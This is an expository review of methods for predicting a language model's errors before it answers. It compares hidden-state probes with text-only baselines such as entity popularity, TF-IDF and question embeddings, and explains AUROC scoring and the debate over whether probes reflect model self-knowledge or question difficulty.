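# Text-only baselines for predicting language model errors from the question alone

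## Predicting a model's errors before it answers

A large language model writes its wrong answers as fluently as its right ones, so a reader can seldom tell them apart by tone. Error prediction uses other means to tell them apart. In the version covered here, a small classifier estimates, before the model writes anything, whether its answer will be right. A system with a good estimate could decline to answer, look the fact up, or hand the question to a larger model. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used such estimates to divide questions among a pool of models. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, they matched the best single model at up to 70% lower cost.

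Predictions of a model's errors made before it answers often beat chance by a wide margin. Researchers disagree about whether this success comes from something inside the model or from the question itself, which anyone can read.

### From question to grade

One example question, "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?", comes from a set that Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) built from public tables in *No Answer Needed*. The *target model* is the model whose errors one wants to predict. It receives the question as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer and token position, it computes a long list of numbers, the *hidden state*. The experimenter saves the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Kazei (2026) explains in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* that the model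 has then processed the whole prompt but generated nothing, and that at the final layer only one more step separates the hidden state from the first token of the answer. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 28 layers, the experimenter saves 29 lists of 2,048 numbers per question, one for the input and one for each layer.

The target model then answers, and a grader compares the answer with a reference and assigns a *correctness label* of 1 for right or 0 for wrong. Cencerrado and colleagues count "I don't know" as wrong. After a few thousand questions, the experimenter has a table of hidden states and labels, and trains a classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the label from the hidden state. The experimenter then tests the probe on questions that were not used in training.

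Probes are usually simple by design. Cencerrado and colleagues average a model's hidden states separately over the questions it answered right and the questions it answered wrong, then draw a line from the wrong-answer average to the right-answer average. A new question's score is the position of its hidden state h along that line, (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖, where w is the right-answer average minus the wrong-answer average and μ is the midpoint between them. Because the classifier is so simple, it can succeed only if the hidden state already holds the information in an accessible form. It also needs little data. On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, 160 examples gave solid performance and 2,560 did as well as the full 48,540.

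Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that a classifier with access to the finished answer can end up judging the answer's text, which tells us little about the state of the model that wrote it. Predicting errors before the model answers prevents this, but the classifier can still rely on the question rather than the model's state.

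### Scoring a predictor

Plain accuracy is a poor measure of how well a predictor works. Qwen3-1.7B answered 30% of the questions in Kazei's benchmark correctly, so a predictor that always predicts "wrong" is 70% accurate without having learned anything. Most of the literature therefore reports AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) describes AUROC as the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen correctly answered question a higher score than a randomly chosen wrongly answered one, with a tie counting as half.

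Suppose a model answers six questions, three right and three wrong. The predictor gave the right ones scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the wrong ones 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. That makes nine pairs:

| | Wrong, 0.6 | Wrong, 0.4 | Wrong, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, 0.9** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Right, 0.7** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Right, 0.4** | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The entries add up to 7.5 out of a possible 9, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Halving all six scores would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on their order.

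An AUROC means little without a baseline to compare it with. If a probe reaches 0.80, its *margin* over guessing, which scores 0.50, is 0.30. But if a classifier that sees only the question's text reaches 0.70 on the same test questions, the probe's margin over that classifier is only 0.10.

A margin of 0.10 is harder to achieve near the top of the scale than near the bottom, so some authors also report the *share of gap closed*, the margin divided by the distance from the baseline to a perfect score. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) computes it as (probe − baseline) / (1 − baseline). A probe at 0.80 over a baseline of 0.50 closes 0.30 of a gap of 0.50, or 60%. Over a baseline of 0.70, the same score closes 0.10 of a gap of 0.30, or 33%. The two statistics can rank two probes differently. A probe at 0.95 over a baseline of 0.90 has a margin of 0.05, half that of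 the previous example, but it closes 50% of its gap.

The baseline's strength depends heavily on the questions. *HARISSA* (2026), a study of small models that run on local devices, trained a text classifier, ModernBERT, on the questions alone. The classifier scored 0.74 on BBH, a mixed set of hard reasoning tasks, and 0.53 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. A probe that scored 0.80 would be a modest improvement on BBH and a large one on MedQA.

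Kazei scores each probe by accuracy, not AUROC, against the strongest of four baselines built from the prompt. Kazei notes that this procedure favors the probe, because the probe's score is the best of 29 layers while the baseline's is the best of only four attempts. Even an uninformative hidden state would therefore tend to show a slightly positive margin, so Kazei advises distrusting margins within a couple of percentage points of zero.

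### Two readings of a successful probe

Kazei puts the central question in one line: does the probe read the model's state, or the question?

The probe may be picking up something like the model's own confidence, which philosophers call a *credence*, or degree of belief. In that case, the hidden state reflects whether the question about Hungerford brought up a firm association with a country. Alternatively, the probe may be picking up how hard the question is. Hungerford is a small town, and a question about a small town is harder than one about Paris for nearly any model or person. A classifier that has learned this will predict errors well without any information about what this particular model has stored.

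Seo and colleagues distinguish self-awareness from question-awareness. In their example, a model is strong in science and weak in history, so a probe can score well at predicting which of its answers are correct just by identifying each question's subject. They also describe SelfAware, a dataset meant to measure whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge. Models must separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" That question has the same label for every model, whatever the model knows, so labelling it correctly requires only understanding the question. Such a label depends on *question-side information*, which anyone can learn from the question, rather than *model-side information*, which depends on the particular target model.

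A model's hidden states can encode how hard people find a problem more clearly than how likely the model is to solve it. Lugoloobi and colleagues used contest problems with difficulty ratings based on real students' results. They trained separate probes on the same hidden states to predict the difficulty for students and the model's own success rate. The rank correlations were 0.83 to 0.87 for student difficulty and 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate.

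One can tell the two readings apart by comparing the probe with an *outside observer*, meaning any predictor without access to the target model's hidden states or output probabilities. The hidden state at the last prompt token depends only on the prompt and the target model's weights (the numbers fixed in training). An outside observer has the prompt but not the weights, which makes it the natural control. If the probe predicts better than a good outside observer on the same questions, access to the model's hidden states has helped.

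One kind of outside observer, a *text-only baseline*, works from the question's text or from facts one can look up from it, such as how well known the person in the question is. It may use TF-IDF, which counts the words in the question and gives less weight to words common everywhere, or a *question embedding*, a vector that another model produces to summarise the question's meaning. AI evaluation researchers use the term *assessor* for a model that learns to predict another system's success from features of the task. Another kind of outside observer, a *peer probe*, is trained on the hidden states of a different language model as it processes the same question, whereas a *self-probe* is trained on the target model's own hidden states.

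An outside observer can still know something about the target model, because the observer's training data normally include labels for whether the model's past answers were correct. From these it can learn, for example, that the model does badly on questions about Olympic medals. Anyone who kept a record of the model's answers could learn the same thing.

A text-only baseline can mislead in two ways. If the baseline is weak, the probe's margin over it includes information available from the question, which can be mistaken for evidence that the probe detects the model's confidence. If a strong baseline matches the probe, the probe may still be detecting confidence rather than question difficulty, because the two tend to be correlated. Equal scores show only that the prediction didn't require access to the model's internals.

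### How error prediction came to be called self-knowledge

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known early work. The researchers trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They randomly sampled 30 answers from the model for each TriviaQA question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training set received 20 copies of the question labeled "known" and 10 labeled "not known". The researchers added an extra output to the model, read it at the question's last token, and fine-tuned the whole model along with it. This differs from a probe in the strict sense, which leaves the target model unchanged. With a 52-billion-parameter model, P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new TriviaQA questions.

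P(IK) also depended on context. The model estimated an 18% chance of correctly answering which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. Placing a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised the estimate to 78%. This looks like self-assessment, but an outside observer given the same article would presumably raise its estimate too.

Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the model might be learning how hard a question is in general. To test this, they compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training texts, using only TriviaQA questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. Model A alone answered 650 correctly, and model B alone answered 826. Model A's average P(IK), its predicted probability of knowing the answer, was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only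 B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on its own successes and 0.409 on A's. If the scores had tracked only a shared scale of difficulty, both models should have given higher scores to the same set of questions. Each gave higher scores to its own successes, so some of the signal was specific to the model, but the difference was only about six percentage points.

In a second test, they trained both model A and model B to predict their own and each other's successes. Model B's successes were predicted better by the version trained from B than by the one trained from A (0.872 against 0.846), but the two did equally well at predicting model A's (0.863). They called the results "mixed but encouraging".

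The paper's discussion nevertheless lists self-knowledge among the components of an honest AI system, and defines it as whether systems "know what they know" and predict their own behaviour accurately. The term remained in use, and *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a line of research that framed confidence estimation as drawing out a model's self-knowledge, and so assumed that the model has privileged information about its own answers. Seo and colleagues likewise found that earlier papers often treated success at predicting errors as self-awareness, without trying to separate out the part that came from the question.

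Several groups have tested that assumption since 2025, and their conclusions differ. Xiao and colleagues found that a language model generally predicts its own correctness no better than an unrelated model does. Ashuach and colleagues found the same on full test sets. On questions where the models' results differ, however, they found that self-probes had a modest advantage in factual recall and none in mathematics. Cencerrado and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of a signal that the question's text does not contain.

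### A ceiling from random sampling

Some errors cannot be predicted before the model answers. A language model usually chooses each token by a weighted random draw, so it can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. The question and the hidden state at the last prompt token are the same on every attempt, so a text-only baseline and a probe must each give all attempts the same score.

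*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software repair. An AI agent tried two tasks ten times each, and solved the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that knew these rates exactly, and scored each attempt by its task's rate, would have an AUROC of 0.900 across the two tasks. The ten successes and ten failures make 100 success-failure pairs. In 81 of them, the success is on the easy task and the failure is on the hard one, so the predictor orders them correctly. In 18, both attempts are at the same task, so the scores tie and each pair counts as half. In the last pair, the success is on the hard task and the failure is on the easy one, so the predictor orders them incorrectly. The total is 90 out of 100. Within either task, the AUROC is 0.500 because every attempt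 gets the same score.

Bulut states that if attempts at a question are independent draws with a fixed chance of success, no score that depends only on the question and the model can do better than ranking questions by that chance. This ceiling depends on how many questions the model solves only some of the time. It is 1 if the model always solves some questions and never solves the others, but 0.5, no better than guessing, if the model solves every question half the time.

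Real ceilings seem fairly high. Bulut took 128 mathematics problems with 256 attempts at each, scored each attempt by the success rate of the other 255, and got 0.981. On tau2-bench, a test of agents that use software tools, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues computed ceilings between 0.941 and 0.976. The tau2-bench figures are probably somewhat too high, because each task had only about four attempts and each attempt's own outcome is included in the success rate used to predict it.

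Experimenters can also avoid much of the noise in the labels. Cencerrado and colleagues had the model take its most probable token at every step (*greedy decoding*), which makes the answer, and so the label, repeatable. Kadavath and colleagues kept the random sampling but, for the AUROC, labelled a question as known when more than half of its 30 answers were right, which averages out most of the noise. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that greedy decoding makes a probe's task easier by reducing label noise, but their figures support this for only one of three models. The probe for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 0.84 on greedy answers and 0.76 on the majority vote of five sampled ones. The probe for the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about the same on both (0.79 and 0.80), and the one for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B scored higher on the majority vote (0.68 and 0.85).

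Where the ceiling applies, it limits both the probe and the baseline, so it cannot create a margin between them. It does distort the share of gap closed, which assumes that a perfect score is possible. If the ceiling is 0.90, a probe that scores 0.80 against a baseline of 0.70 has closed half of the gap that any predictor could close before the model answers, but the share calculated against a perfect score is only a third.

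## Entity popularity as a predictor of factual errors

The simplest text-only baseline uses one number, the popularity of the entity in the question, to predict whether the target model will answer correctly. For "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?", the experimenter looks up the monthly views of Hungerford's Wikipedia page and predicts a correct answer if the count exceeds a threshold fitted to the model's correctness labels. Some researchers instead count the languages in which Wikipedia has a page about the entity.

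### Popularity on PopQA

To test the idea, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, for *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and turned them into questions using one template for each of 16 relations. For example, the template for film directors produces "Who was the director of Black?" Most entities are obscure, so they drew well-known ones more often than a random sample would. The resulting wide range of popularity makes its effect easier to detect.

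They gave the questions to ten models and correlated the logarithm of the subject's monthly page views with whether each answer was correct. The correlation was positive for almost every relation. It was about 0.1 for GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small model, and roughly 0.4 for the strongest version of GPT-3. Larger models did better mainly on questions about famous subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right and GPT-3 only 19%.

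Popularity was a weak predictor of errors on questions where a model could guess the answer. Accuracy was low and strongly linked to popularity on questions about a film's director or a book's author. On questions about which country a place is in, accuracy was high and showed no visible trend with popularity, probably because the place's name often reveals the country. In the Hungerford question, for example, the town is obscure, but its English-sounding name may be enough for a model to guess the country. On EntityQuestions, an older dataset of the same kind, the models did well on the capitals of both the best-known and the least-known places. The names of many of the obscure places contained the answer, as with the canton of Marseille-Belsunce.

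Mallen and colleagues set a separate popularity threshold for each relation and gave the model a retrieved Wikipedia passage only when the subject's popularity fell below it. The best such system answered 46.5% of PopQA correctly, more than any system that always retrieved or never did. The relation is part of the question's text, so a predictor with 16 thresholds is still a text-only baseline, and a stronger one than a predictor with a single threshold.

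Searching for an entity by name can also return the wrong one. "In what country is Pierre?" is about the capital of South Dakota, but a search for the name returned a basketball player. PopQA avoids the problem because each question keeps its link to Wikidata. EntityQuestions has no such links, and only 82% of its questions had a subject that matched exactly one Wikidata entity.

### What popularity stands in for

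Popularity is useful because it is a proxy for how often a fact appeared in the model's training data. Few developers publish their training data, so researchers can seldom check how good a proxy it is. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, checked this for OLMo, a family of models with public training data, by counting mentions of 2,000 entities in 7.4 trillion tokens. The counts had an average rank correlation of 0.755 with Wikipedia page views across five types of entity. Among the 200 rarest entities of each type, the average was only 0.10, and for people and places the correlation was about zero.

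The study's design exaggerates this contrast. Its sample includes only the rarest and most frequent entities from a larger pool, which raises the overall correlation. The correlation among rare entities is lower partly because they span a narrow range of popularity. Even so, page views appear much better at separating famous entities from obscure ones than at ranking the obscure ones, which are the ones models most often get wrong.

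An entity's popularity is also a rough guide to how often any one fact about it appears. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained 12 small models on a copy of Wikipedia in which they had marked the mentions of each entity, including pronouns and nicknames. This let them count the passages that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. This joint count tracked accuracy on PopQA better than page views or mentions of the subject alone. Even so, during training, their largest model learned some facts that it had encountered ten times or fewer and forgot some that it had encountered more than a thousand times.

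A text-only baseline cannot use the joint count, which is how often the question's entity and the correct answer appear together, unless the experimenter already knows the answer, in which case there is no need to ask the model. Many findings about fact frequency therefore help explain errors but cannot be used to predict them from the question alone.

*Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) compared the popularity of the subject, the popularity of the correct answer, and the joint count of the two as predictors of accuracy. It used three sets of questions, which asked who directed a film, who performed a song, and where a basketball player was born. Popularity was the number of languages in which an entity has a Wikipedia page. Each signal's correlation with accuracy was computed controlling for the others. On songs, the joint count had correlations of 0.21 to 0.39 across six models,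 compared with 0.01 to 0.23 for the song's popularity. On films, the two were about equal. On basketball players, the popularity of the birthplace was the best predictor for two of the three models. A model that guesses a big city when it is unsure will be right more often about players born in big cities, however famous they are.

They also tested the popularity of the question's entity as the sole predictor, with a threshold fitted to each model. Averaged over the six models, it predicted correctness on 70% of film questions, 68% of song questions and 55% of basketball questions. The first two figures are less impressive than they look, because always predicting the more common outcome would score 50% to 75%, depending on the model. The third is little better than guessing. The median film had 22 Wikipedia pages among those whose director ChatGPT named correctly and 18 among those it got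 wrong. The two groups overlap too much for any threshold to separate them well.

Two further results explain some of the overlap. Ni and colleagues compared facts with the same joint count and found that models did better when the relation made up a larger share of the entity's popularity. For example, the director may be the main thing people write about an obscure film, but only one of hundreds of details they write about a famous one. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Pythia-12B's accuracy rose with the frequency of both the entity and the particular name used in the question, though the link with entity frequency was stronger. Page views can't capture the effect of the name, because they are the same whichever name the question uses.

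### Popularity and current models

Most of the models in these studies are small or old. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could reproduce it when given the original passage up to that point, and as recallable if the model also answered questions about it without context, in different wordings and in both directions (from subject to answer and back).

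Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning first, it could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed pages. For the strongest models, then, popularity no longer predicts mainly whether a model has stored a fact, but whether it can recall the fact without reasoning.

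When Gemini 3 Pro reasoned before answering, its recall rose to about 96% for popular facts and 83% for rare ones, and the gap between them shrank from 21 points to 12.5. Even so, popularity predicted errors slightly better with reasoning than without. The model missed rare facts 2.4 times as often as popular ones without reasoning (37% against 15%) and about four times as often with it (17% against 4%). A predictor that scores every popular fact above every rare one would have an AUROC of 0.64 without reasoning and 0.67 with it. Both figures overstate how well popularity predicts errors, because the comparison leaves out the middle three-fifths of pages by popularity.

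In some settings popularity has stopped tracking accuracy. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked models to state whatever they knew about an entity, and checked the statements against Wikipedia and other web pages. They measured popularity by the number of Wikidata statements about the entity. The share of statements that the sources supported moved in different directions for different models:

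| Model | Least popular | Middle | Most popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Each figure is based on 500 statements, so the small differences for Llama 4 Scout could be chance. The decline for GPT-5.4 is probably real, but it does not mean that the model has less information about famous entities, since it also covered more of the reference facts about the most popular entities than about the others (47% against 34%). In open-ended writing, a model can keep to safe statements about an obscure town and include riskier ones about a famous town. It cannot do this when it must answer a set question, so these results do not carry over directly to error prediction.

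Popularity also fails as a predictor when a model makes almost no errors. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on obscure facts for which sources give differing accounts. The three strongest models almost always recalled at least one verified answer, so ordinary grading would leave hardly any errors to predict. Under a stricter standard that required every documented answer, even the best open-weight model with more than a trillion parameters gave a complete answer only 52% of the time.

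### KEEN and the strength of the popularity baseline

In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) made an early comparison between popularity and a probe. Their probe, KEEN, uses only an entity's name to predict a model's average accuracy on several questions about that entity. They put the name into the prompt "This document describes …", took the hidden states at the name's last token from three layers about three-quarters of the way through the model, and averaged them. The probe computes a weighted sum of the averages and maps it to a value between 0 and 1. They used 3,472 entities from PopQA, with about five questions each, and tested the probe on entities held out from training.

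The correlations with the model's actual accuracy were:

| Predictor | GPT2-XL | Pythia 6B | Pythia 12B | LLaMA2 7B | LLaMA2 13B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page views | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| KEEN | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

KEEN's correlation is about twice the baseline's for every model, but the baseline is weak. The probe learned its weights from more than 2,000 labelled entities, whereas the baseline was the raw page count with nothing fitted. The correlation also measures how well the points fit a straight line, and a few very popular pages can dominate that fit.

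The scale used to measure popularity can matter a great deal. In a footnote, Gottesman and Geva report that they also tried the logarithm of page views with a cut-off. In a second task, predicting what share of the claims in a model-written biography would be true, this raised the baseline for Vicuna 13B from 0.37 to 0.65, which removed almost all of the margin between it and KEEN, which scored 0.66. They report that KEEN stayed ahead in every other case, but not by how much, so it remains unclear how far KEEN outperforms a well-built popularity baseline on question answering.

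Later work gives more reason to think that an outside observer could predict errors better by using more than page views. Page views are a weak guide to training frequency among rare entities, as Mozafari and colleagues found, and they don't capture entity type. The KEEN probe seems to use entity type. When Gottesman and Geva translated its weights into words, the words that raised predicted accuracy included "Players", "Senator" and "Movie". Pythia 12B averaged 35% accuracy over all entities, but 60% on questions about Aston Villa and 75% on AC Milan. An outside observer could look up whether an entity is a football club as easily as its page views.

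Popularity and KEEN each give one score per entity, so neither can predict which questions about a given entity, such as Napoleon, a model will get wrong.

### Questions cut down to their nouns

To study the role of entities, Ashuach and colleagues ran a *lexical-only* control alongside their main comparison of self-probes and peer probes. They extracted the named entities and noun phrases from each question and put them into a sentence of the form "This text discusses A, B, and C." The target model read this sentence in place of the question, and a probe on the resulting hidden states had to predict whether the model would answer the original question correctly.

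The table gives the share of the original probe's above-chance AUROC that survived, averaged over three models:

| Questions | Share kept |
|---|---|
| Mintaka (general knowledge) | 53.7% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 75.0% |
| HotpotQA (facts that need combining) | 73.5% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 75.6% |
| GSM1K (grade-school arithmetic) | almost none |

For example, a probe that scored 0.80 on full trivia questions would score 0.725 if it kept 75% of its advantage over guessing. On GSM1K, the stripped version scored about 0.49, about the same as guessing. A word such as "eigenvalue" is a clue to how hard a competition problem is, but "savings account" is no clue to the arithmetic that follows.

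These results show that a probe needs little of a factual question's grammar. A predictor without access to the target model might not do as well, because the stripped text still passes through that model, whose hidden states may reflect how often each name appeared in its training data. The control also does not isolate entities, because it can retain nouns such as "director" and "capital". These nouns often reveal the relation, which PopQA showed to be a strong predictor by itself. A text-only baseline would need to give the same nouns to a classifier that does not use the target model.

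### Whether familiarity is knowledge

If a probe works entirely by detecting how familiar an entity is to the model, one can argue that it measures only a property of the question. Familiarity follows from how often the entity appears in the training text, so the probe is indirectly estimating that frequency, and anyone with the text could make the same prediction by counting the mentions.

The number of times an entity appears in the training text may predict whether a model answers correctly, and anyone may be able to look it up, but it describes only the text. Familiarity is what training on that text left in the model, and knowing a simple fact may consist of little else. A model that places Hungerford in England presumably does so because training linked the name to the country, and the probe may be detecting the strength of that link.

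Both arguments can be right, because one is about who could have made the prediction and the other is about what the hidden state is. Popularity, like any text-only baseline, can settle only the first question.

Cases where a model's familiarity with an entity differs from the entity's public popularity can show which of the two the hidden state tracks. Gottesman and Geva created such a case by further training LLaMA2 7B on Wikipedia passages about 20 entities, one entity at a time. The model's accuracy on questions about them rose by 0.16 on average, and KEEN's score rose by 0.18. The entities were no more popular than before, so a popularity baseline would have missed the change. Mozafari and colleagues had OLMo judge which entity was more popular in many pairs. Among rare entities, the larger model's ranking had a correlation of 0.31 with the training counts, against 0.10 for page views.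 The model had retained some information about its own training that page views lacked.

Other evidence suggests that a model can be familiar with an entity and still answer questions about it incorrectly. The further training also lowered accuracy on entities it did not cover. Gottesman and Geva selected 85 of these because KEEN had missed the drop. Accuracy on them fell from 0.50 to 0.24, while the probe's score stayed about the same. Most of the lost accuracy came back when they took the hidden states for the entity's name from a middle layer and inserted them near the end of the model, skipping the layers between. KEEN had detected information that was still in the hidden states but that the model was failing to use in its answers.

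Familiarity with a subject can also cause errors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divides wrong answers into those that draw on the model's associations with the subject and those that do not. For the least popular subjects, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were wrong by association and 94% were wrong without association. For the most popular, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. The hidden states for the subject were about as strong when the model was wrong by association as when it was correct. A probe that detects only familiarity, or a baseline that uses page views, would therefore give both kinds of answer a high score.

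Familiarity with an entity is thus better seen as only part of knowing a fact about it. Comparing questions about the same entity would show whether a probe detects anything more. Page views and familiarity with the name are the same for all such questions, so a probe that can still tell which ones the model will answer correctly must be using something else. That could still be information in the question's wording, such as whether it asks for Napoleon's birthplace or his military academy.

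## Classifiers trained on the words and meaning of the question

Unlike a popularity baseline, a classifier trained on question text can give different scores to "Where was Napoleon born?" and "Which military academy did Napoleon attend?" It learns from the same correctness labels as a probe, but its input is a representation of the question's text instead of a hidden state. After a few thousand examples, it may learn that the target model usually gets birthplaces right and schools wrong.

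Such a classifier is a kind of assessor, a model that estimates the probability R̂(r | π, μ) that a system π will produce a result r on a problem μ. Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022) introduced the term in *Training on the Test Set* and proposed that every deployed AI system should come with its own assessor. Evaluators normally average a system's test results into one accuracy figure, whereas an assessor is trained on them.

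In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment in which people predicted GPT-4's successes only slightly better than chance. PredictaBoard is a benchmark for assessors, built from the results of 41 language models on thousands of exam and reasoning questions. Assessors may use the model's hidden states on the question but not its answers, so probes can be compared with text classifiers. The benchmark scores each assessor together with its target model, because a model that always fails is the easiest to predict. The score is the share of questions the pair can accept while keeping the error rate on accepted questions below a tolerance such as 10%.

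### From word counts to fine-tuned encoders

Text classifiers range from rules based on a single number to neural networks with billions of parameters. The simplest uses only the question's length in words. Long mathematics problems tend to have more conditions and steps, so length often predicts errors on them better than guessing does, and it takes almost no computation. This classifier can distinguish the two questions about Napoleon only by their word counts.

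TF-IDF with logistic regression uses the words themselves. It represents each question as a list of numbers, one for every word in the training questions. Each number is the count of that word in the question multiplied by log(N / n), where N is the number of training questions and n is the number that contain the word. If there are 6,000 training questions and "find" occurs in 3,000 of them, its multiplier is log 2, or about 0.7. If "eigenvalue" occurs in six, its multiplier is log 1,000, or about 6.9. Logistic regression then learns one weight per word, adds up the weighted numbers and converts the sum into a probability of error. Training takes seconds on a laptop, and one can see from the weights which words predict errors.

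A bag-of-words classifier can detect topics, names and typical phrasings, but only through words that occurred in training. If "eigenvalue" was in the training questions and "eigenvector" was not, the classifier has no weight for "eigenvector". It also ignores word order. Researchers often remove very common words first, and standard lists of these include "when" and "where", so "When was Napoleon born?" and "Where was Napoleon born?" become identical.

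A question embedding avoids the problem of unseen words because it gives words with similar meanings similar vectors. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses a simple version that averages a fixed vector for each word. It passes the result to a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Trees can learn combinations, such as "long and about geometry", that a linear classifier cannot. Averaging loses the word order, but newer embedding models such as Sentence-BERT process the whole sentence in order. The embedding model's weights stay frozen, so the experimenter can compute each embedding once and reuse it for every target model.

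The main weakness of frozen embeddings is that they come from models trained for other purposes, such as finding texts on the same topic. They may hold little information about what makes a question hard, such as the number of steps in a calculation. Their size can also be a problem, since a classifier with thousands of inputs and few training questions easily fits noise. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) reports that OpenAI's embeddings beat the other text features more often than not, and that the first 1,024 of their 3,072 numbers were enough.

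Fine-tuning a text encoder adjusts the embedding model's weights to predict the correctness labels, so the encoder can learn to represent the features of the text that matter for a particular target model. *HARISSA* uses a fine-tuned ModernBERT classifier. Fine-tuning requires a graphics processor and must be repeated for each target model, and a large encoder can memorise peculiarities of its training set. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* also fine-tunes LLaMA-3.1-8B, a language model as large as many of the target models in this literature, to predict another model's errors from the question alone.

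The same work tests an assessor that uses 19 ratings of each question instead of its text. Eighteen cover the demands the question makes on a solver, and one covers how hard the answer is to guess. A random forest predicts success from the ratings, which makes its predictions easier to explain than predictions based on an embedding.

Collecting labels often takes more work than any other part of building these classifiers, because someone must run the target model on thousands of questions and grade the answers. A probe needs the same labels.

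### Word counts against probes in mathematics and code

Lugoloobi and colleagues compared their probes with length and TF-IDF on mathematics and programming problems. They chose the probe's layer, token position and regularisation (a penalty on large weights) on validation data. For the text classifiers, they had only the regularisation to choose. The table gives AUROCs for some of the models. The mathematics scores are averages over three datasets, and the code scores are for LiveCodeBench, where a problem counts as solved if any of five attempts works.

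| Target model | Task | Linear probe | TF-IDF | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics, greedy | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, greedy | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics, greedy | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | Mathematics, majority of five | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | Mathematics, majority of five | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
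| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Code | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Code | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Code | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The probe usually scores higher than TF-IDF. The largest average margin is 0.20, for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but that model's margin varies widely between datasets. On MATH, which has 5,000 test problems, the probe scored 0.837 and TF-IDF scored 0.762. On GSM8K, which has 1,319 grade-school word problems in its test set, the scores were 0.762 and 0.581. On AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, they were 0.911 and 0.589.

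The AIME scores mean very little because the model solved only two of the 30 problems, which leaves 2 × 28 = 56 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The probe ordered 51 of these pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.911, and TF-IDF ordered 33 correctly, for an AUROC of 0.589. Both scores could have changed a great deal if either of the two solved problems had been different. Yet AIME has as much weight in the average as MATH. Without AIME, the probe's average margin over TF-IDF is 0.13.

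Length beats the linear probe for Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics (0.73 against 0.68), but there are reasons to doubt this result. A nonlinear probe on the same hidden states scored 0.75. The model also solved none of the AIME problems with greedy decoding, and AUROC is undefined when no answer is right, so it is unclear what the average includes. The two length scores for the 1.5B models may also have been swapped, because length averages 0.73 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in the paper's results by dataset but 0.61 in its summary. If they were swapped, length would not beat the probe for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and it would be a better baseline than TF-IDF for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

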